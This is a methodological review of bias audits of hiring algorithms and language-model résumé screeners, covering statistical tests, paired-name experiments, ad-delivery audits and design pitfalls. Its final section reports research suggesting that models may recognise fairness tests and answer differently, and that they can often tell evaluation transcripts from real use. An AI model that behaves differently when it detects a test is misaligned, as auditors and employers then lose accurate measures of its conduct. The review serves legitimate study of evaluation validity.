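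Errors in inferring applicants' race usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a system selects 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. The auditor assigns each applicant to their most likely race, but a fifth of the people in the "Black" group are White and a tenth of those in the "White" group are Black. If these errors are unrelated to who was selected, the measured rates will be 58.5% for the "White" group and 48% for the "Black" group. The ratio rises to 0.82, and the system appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

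Using probabilities instead of sorting people into groups does not fully solve this problem. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, explain that the errors in BISG often correlate with the outcome under study, which generally shrinks the estimated gap. Their correction assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. This assumption might be reasonable for a system that scores games, but it is much less safe for one that reads résumés with names on them, because the surname itself might change the score. An auditor should first report results for people who stated their race, then use inferred race as a check on those results.

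### Vendors' studies of their own products

Vendors have hiring records that outside researchers lack, but they also have a commercial interest in the results. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared nine general-purpose language models with Match Score, a hiring model made by their employer, Eightfold. They used about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, with names and contact details removed from the résumés. They counted a candidate as selected by a model if they scored at or above that model's median.

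Match Score's lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957. Among the language models, DeepSeek R1 did best at 0.809, and the other eight fell below 0.8. Match Score was also more accurate. It would rate a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models. Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that a purpose-built model can be fairer and more accurate, and that employers should not rely on off-the-shelf language models without extensive safeguards.

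These claims come from an interested party, and parts of the design favoured its product. Match Score was trained on hiring data, while the language models received only a prompt. Candidates counted as successful if, for example, they reached an on-site interview. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings before choosing whom to interview, the ratings partly caused the outcomes they were meant to predict. The cut-off was lenient enough that Match Score selected more than 60% of every racial group, and a stricter one could have shown larger gaps.

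The biggest weakness is that the impact ratios pool all the jobs, as pymetrics's own analysis did. Pooling can create a gap between groups as well as hide one. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants from each group and another accepts 20%. If 80 of 100 people from group A and 20 of 100 from group B apply to the first job, and the rest apply to the second, the pooled acceptance rates are 68% for A and 32% for B, even though each job accepts both groups at the same rate. So Match Score's near-parity may hide gaps in particular jobs, and some of the language models' gaps may come from differences in which jobs each group applied to.

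Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the language models' gaps to inherent bias, but the candidates differed in many ways besides race. GPT-4o's lowest racial ratio, 0.774, came from comparing Native American candidates, selected at a rate of 59.3%, with Asian candidates, selected at 76.6%. The model selected Black and White candidates at similar rates, 65.9% and 68.5%. Every model rated the same résumés, and the most accurate one had the smallest racial gap, which is some evidence that accuracy need not require a large gap. An independent auditor would need to repeat the comparison job by job, preferably with newer language models.

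### Testing from outside with accounts and advertisements

Most auditors have no access to a vendor's records, so they have to use the system as a customer would. On a résumé search engine, an auditor can open a recruiter's account, search for the same job title in many cities, record the order of the results, and compare the ranks of men and women with similar experience. An unexplained gap is not proof of bias, because the site may also use information that it does not display, such as how recently someone logged in. The auditor can get a firmer answer by adding invented profiles and running a paired test.

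Job advertisements need a separate audit because people who never see an advertisement don't apply, so they don't appear in the employer's records. Even when an advertiser on Facebook leaves the audience open to everyone, the platform's algorithm chooses which users see the advertisement. An auditor can buy advertisements without targeting by sex and then read the platform's report on who saw them.

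The campaign group Global Witness ran Facebook advertisements for real jobs in Britain without asking Facebook to favour either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advertisement for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the one for pilots. Women made up 95% of those who saw the one for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists. But there are more qualified male mechanics than female ones, so an algorithm that targeted qualified people would also produce some imbalance.

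*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) controlled for qualifications by comparing pairs of job ads that ran at the same time. The ads in each pair were for similar jobs with the same required qualifications, but at different companies, one of which employed a larger share of women. Differences in qualifications therefore could not explain why one ad reached more women. Facebook delivered the paired ads unequally by sex. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, although this kind of test can miss a small effect.

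The unequal delivery could come from biased training data or from the platform's attempt to show people advertisements they are likely to click. If women have clicked less often on advertisements from mostly male companies, an algorithm that favors likely clicks will show them fewer of those advertisements, and they will have less chance to apply.

The latest official finding appears to come from France's independent rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits. On 10 October 2025 it ruled that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements treats users differently by sex and that this is indirect discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The watchdog recommended that Facebook's owner, Meta, correct the problem and gave the company three months to report what it would do, NDTV reported. Meta said it disagreed and was considering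 its options.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had reached a similar conclusion on 18 February 2025. Dotto reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Institute found Facebook mainly showed "typically female professions" to women. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* identifies the decision as Opinion 2025-17. A lawyer for one of the groups that brought the complaint said in an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that the test advertisements had also reached some age groups more than others, but that the Institute did not find age discrimination. She said the groups suspected that race mattered too, but could see only sex and age in their results.

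The Dutch decision is especially useful to outside auditors because it does not require them to prove exactly how an algorithm works, which they could hardly do without the company's records. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute considered Global Witness's tests sufficient to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it.

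## Paired tests of language models that screen job applicants

People without access to an employer's records can still run paired tests on the language model that screens its applicants. Social scientists developed the method to study human decision-makers, and their results are the usual benchmark for the gap a model shows between paired applicants.

### The human baseline

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002 with almost 5,000 invented résumés. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a distinctively Black name on one of each kind. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A White name helped about as much as eight extra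 years of experience. A stronger résumé raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports the much larger experiment that Bommasani and colleagues used for comparison. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, and a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Gao and colleagues quote a gap of 1.6 percentage points from this experiment, but Kline and colleagues give 2.1 as their main result. By that figure, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points matches the employers' gap rather than exceeding it.

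Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between men's and women's response rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. An auditor who finds an average gap of zero should therefore check whether the gap is also near zero for each type of job.

The relative size of a gap also depends on how many people advance. The 3.2-point gap in the first experiment meant 50% more callbacks for White names, while the 2.1-point gap in the second meant only about 9% more, because employers in the second contacted a much larger share of applicants. Kline and colleagues cite a review of recent US experiments in which White applicants typically got 36% more callbacks than Black applicants.

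### Building the test

The auditor starts with job postings like those the system will be used for. Gao and colleagues sampled about 6,000 real entry-level postings in the United States, with a mix of employers similar to that in the 2022 experiment. For each posting they built four pairs of candidates, 24,024 pairs in all, with schools and previous jobs that suited the area and industry.

A human employer would notice two identical résumés, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send résumés that differed and assign the names at random so that the differences would average out. By default, a language model has no access to earlier requests, so an auditor can submit the same application twice and change only the name, which makes the comparison much more precise.

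Gaebler and colleagues started from real applications, which contain more detail than invented ones but are harder to alter. They replaced the applicant's name, title, pronouns and college, and removed mentions of a husband, wife or ethnic background that might contradict the new identity. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes.

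Names need to be chosen carefully because they are the only indication of an applicant's race or sex. Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979 for first names much more common in one racial group than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the records, because many people did not recognise them as such. An auditor can ask a language model the same question. When Gaebler and colleagues did this, the answers in most cases matched the intended race and sex more than 90% of the time. Most of the exceptions were weaker models that refused or gave unusable answers.

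Next, the auditor chooses one prompt and uses it throughout the test. An employer auditing its own system should use the prompt it uses in practice. Gao and colleagues told every model to act as a hiring manager and say only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the candidate should get a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, to zero. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the newer OpenAI models, so the results may not hold for employers who leave it on.

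The auditor then submits the two applications in separate requests and records both answers. Gao and colleagues excluded any response that contained neither "yes" nor "no". An audit should report how many such responses each group received, because a model that refuses more often for one group is also treating people differently.

### From discordant pairs to a significant gap

Pairs in which both candidates advance, or neither does, show nothing about which name the model favours. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs:

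χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the candidate with the White name advanced, and c is the number in which only the one with the Black name did. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and White names would win about 698 of the 1,396. They won 953, more than 13 standard deviations above that. The test statistic of 186 is far above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 1 in the formula is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. The statistic does not measure the size of the effect, so the auditor also divides the difference of 510 by all 24,024 pairs, which gives 2.12 percentage points.

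McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs shared each posting, and a demanding posting can lead a model to reject all eight candidates. Gao and colleagues therefore drew 2,000 random samples of postings, with replacement, and recalculated the gap for each sample. The middle 95% of these gaps ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. The correction did not change any important conclusion in this study, but it could in a smaller one with many candidates per job.

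Names also repeat, because Kline and colleagues had only 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, and Gao and colleagues drew on the same lists. A model's strong response to two or three of those names could produce much of the gap. Gao and colleagues grouped their results by posting but not by name, so their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow for conclusions about Black and White names in general. An auditor can resample names the same way as postings.

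Testing many models also makes false alarms more likely. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with fourteen models a p-value must be below 0.0036 to count as significant. This is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that Bommasani and colleagues used. Two of the fourteen racial gaps, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, were significant before the Bonferroni correction but not after it.

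Before starting, the auditor should work out how many pairs the test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap, a good approximation is:

pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × share of pairs that are discordant ÷ gap²

If 6% of pairs are discordant, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, detecting a gap of 2 percentage points takes about 1,200 pairs, and detecting a gap of half a point takes about 19,000. Clustering raises both numbers. If an employer tests a hundred pairs and finds no gap, that is very weak evidence that none exists.

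### Results for fourteen models

The table shows which group each model favoured in the tests by Gao and colleagues, and by how many percentage points. "None" means no significant gap before the Bonferroni correction.

| Model | Candidates advanced (race test) | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | None | None |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | None | Women, 0.68 |
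| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | None | Women, 0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | None | Women, 5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | Black, 0.37 | None |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | Black, 0.40 | No result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
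| GLM-5.1 | 65% | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, is also the only one that significantly favoured White names or men. It advanced about 92% of candidates with White names and 90% of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.98. The equivalent ratio was 0.67 for the employers in the 2004 experiment and 0.92 for those in the 2022 one. But the model rejected so few candidates that even this small gap meant it rejected those with Black names about a quarter more often than those with White names.

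The largest gap in the table is between men and women. Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, advanced roughly 22% of men and 28% of women with identical profiles. The impact ratio for men was about 0.79, the only one in the study below four fifths.

A model that shows no racial gap can still make arbitrary decisions. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs (12%), but these split almost evenly between the two races. It advanced so few candidates that more than four in ten of those it advanced had a counterpart, identical except for the name, whom it rejected. It may have reacted to particular names, or its answers may have varied at random, which can happen with models on shared servers even at temperature zero. An auditor can check for random variation by submitting some applications twice, unchanged. The model's results deserve some caution because it advanced 45% of candidates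 in the sex test, far more than in the race test, and Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Post-training as the suspected cause

Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training reversed the gap, and Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) propose the same explanation for their own results in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*. If post-training rewards answers that are generous to women and minorities, a model might learn a general leaning that also affects its hiring decisions. This would explain why models from several competing companies lean the same way.

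Comparing finished models cannot prove this, because later models also differ from GPT-3.5-turbo in their pretraining text and size. The missing comparison is between the same model before and after post-training. That test is awkward to run because a model without post-training does not follow instructions reliably, but the auditor could instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no".

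Gao and colleagues also say that the gaps by race and sex are correlated across models, as one would expect if they had a common cause. In their data the correlation is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, but it falls to about −0.07, effectively zero, without GPT-3.5-turbo. So both the reversal and the correlation depend on that one old model, which approved nine in ten candidates.

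Their suggestion that post-training is now bringing models back to neutral has even less support. It fits OpenAI's models, which went from favouring White names by 2.12 points to favouring Black names by 0.61 and then to no significant gap. But the confidence intervals for the last two results overlap, and GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

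### Studies with conflicting results

An earlier study found a strong preference for White names. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan describe a 2024 experiment on embedding models, which retrieve résumés by similarity to a job description. They added 80 names to 554 résumés and compared these résumés with 571 job descriptions. For each description, they selected the closest 10% of résumés and checked whether any group was overrepresented. The results favored White names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%, and never favored Black men over White men.

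Those percentages are shares of tests, so they do not show how large the gaps were. A model that slightly preferred White names in every occupation would score 100%. The experiment also tested only three models, all built from Mistral 7B, so their results are not really independent evidence.

The result is also harder to interpret because the models may have responded partly to how common a name was. Wilson and Caliskan wanted the names to reflect the US population, so they chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names. A Black applicant with a rare name would lose out whether the models responded to race or to rarity, but a White applicant with a rare name might too. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) does show that the models could distinguish suitable résumés, since similarity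 was higher on average when the résumé and the job belonged to the same occupation.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each candidate's education, experience and skills at random rather than using identical pairs, then compared group averages, with statistical controls for the remaining differences. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

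Even a gap of a third of a point out of 100 matters to people near a cut-off. With a pass mark of 80, about 35% of candidates would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than similar White men, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The researchers later extended the study to four more models. According to their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models favoured women and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

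These opposite effects for Black men and Black women nearly cancel out, so An and colleagues found a difference of only 0.07 points between all Black and all White candidates. Gao and colleagues did not report the racial gap by sex, so some of the models with no racial gap in their table could still disadvantage Black men. An audit should report results for each combination of race and sex, even though this requires more pairs.

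Gaebler and colleagues found no such penalty for Black candidates in general. The models' ratings tilted towards women and minorities, and the tilt persisted when the researchers tried to remove it from GPT-3.5. They translated the prompt into another language and back to reword it, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, and replaced the diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports that the study eventually covered 11 models and that the differences were often only a few percentage points.

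The most recent of these audits, *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), tested three current models under conditions meant to provoke bias, including weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and the "culture fit" language that appears in real hiring. The effects of race and sex remained very small. The models did respond to real differences in candidates' quality, so the small effects were not a result of the models ignoring the résumés. Candidates who seemed more experienced did better, but most of that advantage came from how the researchers had built the résumés. The one open-weight model (one that anyone can download) also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status, so its results might have been different if the test had used names alone.

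| Study | Test | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Top 10% of résumés by similarity to the job | 3 embedding models | White names ahead in 85.1% of tests |
| An and colleagues | About 361,000 random résumés, scored 0–100 | GPT-3.5, later 4 more | Women higher, Black men lower |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 801 real applications in 8 versions, rated 1–5 | 8 models, later 11 | Women and minorities slightly higher |
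| Gao and colleagues | 24,024 identical pairs, yes or no | 14 models | From 2.12 points for White names to 3.01 for Black names |
| *Minimal But Conditional* | Résumé evaluation under conditions meant to provoke bias | 3 models | Very small effects |

The age of the models explains only some of this disagreement. Three of the teams tested GPT-3.5. The model favoured White names and men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. It favoured women and penalised Black men when An and colleagues asked for a score, and it favoured women and minorities when Gaebler and colleagues asked for a rating of a full application. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, so the teams may not have tested the same one.

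The pass rate may also have contributed. GPT-3.5 rejected only 9% of candidates in the yes-or-no test, so that result shows which candidates it placed at the bottom, while the pass mark of 80 shows which it placed in the top third. A model could favour one group near the bottom of the range and another near the top, just as the ratings of the Texas applicants favoured different groups at different pass marks.

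*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) notes that even among studies that assess candidates one at a time, some have found favouritism towards minorities and others have found penalties against them. These studies differ in their models, résumés, names and measures all at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains the conflicting results.

### Old discrimination, over-correction or small gaps

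The embedding results, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap and the lower scores for Black men support the view that models reproduce old discrimination. The embedding results are especially worrying because they concern retrieval, which determines whom the later steps consider. There are also signs of older stereotypes in pay. The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring* (2025) describes research in which open-weight models steered equally qualified women towards lower-paid jobs, although Llama-3 did the reverse. But the evidence for this view comes mostly from models that are now two or more years old. In the study by Gao and colleagues, no model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names.

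The evidence for over-correction is broader, particularly on sex. Ten of the twelve newer models with results for sex favoured women, as did all five in the extended study of scores. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) had earlier found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of forced choices between a man and a woman.

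The large employers in the 2022 experiment showed no gap on average between men and women for entry-level jobs, so a model that favours women would create one there, even if some people might welcome the tilt as compensation for discrimination elsewhere. Calling the tilt "over-correction" also implies that a correction caused it, which nobody has shown. The term fits badly with the lower scores for Black men too, since a general tilt towards minorities should have raised their scores.

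The third view is that current gaps are small compared with those of human recruiters. Among the thirteen newer models in the table, the median racial gap in either direction was about 0.6 points, less than a third of the 2.1 points for large US employers. The difference between models and employers is greater when the gaps are measured as a share of those who advance, because most of the models advanced more candidates than the employers did. *Minimal But Conditional* supports this view with a harder test than most.

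Even small gaps can harm many people if a popular model has the same gap at every employer that uses it. Gaps may also be larger in practice than in a simple test. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports gaps of up to 12% in interview rates after researchers added details such as a real company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Some of these models had shown no bias without those details.

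The third view best fits the evidence from simple name tests of chat models released since 2024, although most of the remaining gaps favour women and Black candidates. An employer therefore has reason to expect a small gap, but should still test the model with its own prompt and jobs. This conclusion does not extend to embedding models, which neither Gao and colleagues nor Gaebler and colleagues tested as screeners. An employer whose system retrieves résumés by similarity should test that step separately, by changing the names and counting how many résumés still make the list.

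## Checking that the test measures bias and not its own design

Some studies that change only the name on an application have found that models favour minority applicants, while others have found that models penalise them or treat all groups alike. Some of this disagreement may come from the tests themselves. An audit's design can create a gap when the model has no bias, and a test that is too small or too obvious can miss a real gap.

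Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, argued that much of the conflict depends on how researchers put the question. Lukk had 14 models judge 600 invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modeled on GoFundMe crowdfunding appeals. When models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants received 0.09 points more than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When the same models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 places lower than White claimants, or about one place lower in every fifteen lists. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 places lower, which could be chance, and Black claimants did about as well as White claimants.

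These effects are tiny, but their direction changes with the test format. A researcher who used only ratings would conclude that models favour Asian claimants, and one who used only rankings would conclude the opposite. If the same happens in hiring, an employer cannot rely on a test that uses only one format.

### A reversal that did not reappear

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each field, they took 12 short profiles from a public set that Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) wrote for *AgentFairBench*. They paired each profile with 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They tested five current models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The models rated applications from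 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. Including follow-up tests, the study used 40,726 requests.

Before collecting data, the researchers chose as their primary test whether the difference between Black and White names in hiring would change direction between rating and ranking. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering three minority groups and women across three fields and three formats. None of the 36 was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

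In the primary test, the difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. That interval includes a reversal of the size Lukk reported, so the primary test is largely inconclusive on its own. In the hiring ratings, Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than White names, a difference in the same direction as Lukk's and about half the size. It was barely significant before the correction and not significant after it.

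The choice of primary test is also a little odd, because Lukk found that in rankings the advantage for Black claimants disappeared, while the advantage for Asian claimants became a penalty. Vohra and Ravikiran did make the same comparison for Asian names in hiring and found no sign of a reversal, but the interval ran from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations, far too wide to exclude one.

### Whether the test could have found a gap

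A null result is only informative if the test would have detected a gap that was there. One way to find out is a planted control, a disparity of known size that the auditor adds to the data. Vohra and Ravikiran added four to the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis:

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
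| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities. It could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero, and the disputed ranking penalty lies between them in size.

Morla and colleagues used a cruder control. They replaced the model with a short program that scored people out of 100 and subtracted 25 points from anyone with a Black woman's name, then checked that their software detected the penalty. They also ran a program that treated everyone alike, to check that the software reported no gap. These controls would reveal a broken analysis, but detecting a penalty as large as 25 points is no evidence that the audit could detect a small one. Both kinds of control also bypass the model, so they cannot show whether the model detected the names.

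The auditor should also report the smallest effect that the test had a good chance of detecting. For an 80% chance at the usual 5% threshold, this is:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

In the first round of hiring rankings, the standard error was 0.090 places, so the smallest detectable effect was about 0.25 places, nearly four times the 0.067-place penalty Lukk had found. The test would have missed a real penalty of that size almost nine times in ten. The researchers therefore collected another 12,000 ranked applications for hiring, which lowered the smallest detectable effect to 0.074 places. They did not collect more for lending or triage, where the smallest detectable effects stayed at 0.132 and 0.232 places.

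To claim that a gap is absent or negligible, an auditor needs an equivalence test. An ordinary test starts by assuming that there is no gap and asks whether the data contradict this. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as some margin, and asks whether the data contradict that. In practice, the auditor calculates a 90% interval and checks that all of it lies within the margin. For the enlarged set of hiring rankings, the estimated difference between Black and White names was 0.008 places and the standard error was 0.027:

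0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to 0.052

The margin was 0.067 places in either direction, so the test rules out a gap that large. This is the strongest evidence in the study, but the researchers disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing their first estimate. The result is also for Black names, although the margin comes from Lukk's finding on Asian names.

The ratings narrowly passed the equivalence test, with a 90% interval from about 0.01 to 0.084 points against a margin of 0.090. The data rule out an advantage for Black names as large as Lukk's estimate, but they suggest a small one. Lukk's interval ran from 0.05 to 0.14, so a true advantage of about 0.05 points would fit both studies, and their results on ratings differ less than their conclusions suggest.

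The published effect is a sensible margin for checking an earlier study, but an employer should choose a margin by its consequences, such as how many applicants a gap of that size would push below the cut-off. The same audit can also rule out a meaningful gap in one outcome but not in another. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models identical medical cases with different patients. All differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale, but for decisions on opioids, their first experiment could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

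### Gaps that the design creates

Models tend to favour whichever candidate comes first in a list. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places, more than the penalty Lukk reported. If White names had always come first, the study would have found a racial gap even in models with no racial bias. Differences in the quality of the applications can also create a false gap.

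To prevent this, the researchers rotated names across positions and quality levels. The table shows a simple version with four lists, where 1 is the strongest application and 4 the weakest.

| List | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
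| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Each group appears once in every position and once at every quality level, so neither position nor quality gives any group an advantage on average. This arrangement also disguises the test, because each list looks like an ordinary set of different applicants. In a transparent test, the model receives the same application several times under different names.

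Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false finding because one of their side experiments lacked this balance. They were testing whether the wording of the instructions mattered, and with one new version Black names scored 0.32 standard deviations lower than White names. But an arithmetic quirk in the schedule had paired each application with only some of the names, and Black names had been put on weaker applications. Under the original wording, the applications sent with Black names averaged 2.96 and those sent with White names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01. A second run, in which every application appeared equally often with each group, showed no effect either.

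This mistake is easy to make in any subset of a balanced study. An auditor can easily check for it by calculating the average baseline score of the applications that each group received, which should be the same across groups.

Researchers can use placebo groups to check for differences that arise by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran filled some disguised lists with names of a single race and sex and divided those names into made-up groups. Since the groups don't differ in any relevant way, any gap between them is a false alarm, and its size helps researchers judge how seriously to take a gap between real groups.

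Lukk's study would have benefited from placebo groups. When models divided $10,000 among claimants, the average gap between White claimants and other groups was $36 in transparent tests and $121 in disguised ones. Lukk took this as a sign that transparent tests understate bias. But these figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so chance differences do not cancel out. Disguised lists contain different appeals, which increases the effect of chance, so some of the increase in the gap may be unrelated to race.

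Morla and colleagues made a related error and corrected it. In an early draft, they compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same application. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they read as a substantial disparity. But six random numbers usually cover a wider range than two. With normally distributed noise, the range is 2.25 times as large on average, so noise could account for almost all of the difference they found. A fair comparison uses six repeat runs. Repeat runs matter because commercial models can score identical requests very differently. Claude Haiku gave the same score to an identical request only 35% of the time.

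The rules for answering can also produce a gap. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, had nine open-weight models choose between two résumés, one of which had an extra paragraph about activities and interests that hinted at the candidate's background. When the prompt forbade ties, the results implied an impact ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo-Australian comparison group, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the models declared one at least 94% of the time. When they had to choose, the models mostly picked the first résumé, and they chose résumés with a neutral extra paragraph even more often than those with ethnic cues.

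Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious, and in their test it probably was. But an employer with one interview slot left has to choose between tied applicants. If a model still favours one group after the auditor has balanced the order, that preference will affect real applicants. GPT-4o-mini's preference for women in *Fragile preferences* may be an example. Vohra and Ravikiran left out forced rankings because they expected position to be the only systematic influence on the results, but that is part of what an audit should test. They accept that forcing the models to rank everyone may have caused some of Lukk's reversal.

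### When a model recognises the test

Results from transparent tests are also hard to interpret. When only race or sex varied in Lukk's transparent lists, the typical model divided the money equally every time. In disguised lists, it did so only 2% of the time for race and 28% for sex. Lukk suggests that models may recognise a bias test and give the socially acceptable answer, or may respond to its resemblance to tests in their training data. A third explanation is that the models were right to give identical amounts to people with identical needs.

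Vohra and Ravikiran tried to separate these explanations with lists of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied all of these, just as they tied all the lists that differed only in race, so special caution about race isn't needed to explain the ties. But when the researchers showed the models their earlier requests and asked what the purpose had been, the models described the hobby lists as bias tests 89% of the time, the same rate as for the race lists. Because the lists with nearly identical applications were also recognisable as tests, the experiment could not show which of these two features caused the ties.

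If a model ties every candidate, the reason hardly matters to an auditor. The test gives no estimate of the model's preferences, and real applicants are never identical. A company that reports perfect equality in a transparent ranking test has therefore shown very little about its system.

Measuring whether models recognize a fairness test is also hard. When asked a multiple-choice question, the models labeled 70% of the disguised lists as fairness tests, but also 74% of the placebo lists, in which race did not vary. When they had to answer in their own words, the figures were 2% and 5%, so the multiple-choice options had apparently suggested the answer.

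Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) also found in *EvalDetectBench* that results depended on the question, but the 12 models they studied could generally tell tests from real use. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best, so this problem will probably grow.

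A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Some of the evidence that recognition might change behaviour comes from *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025), in which six open-weight models chose pronouns for people with traits such as long hair. When the prompt mentioned gender or took the form of a test question, the models tended to use "he" less and "they" more. Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often shifted or reversed the measured bias. However, mentioning gender also changes what the question is about, so the models may not have answered differently because they recognised a test.

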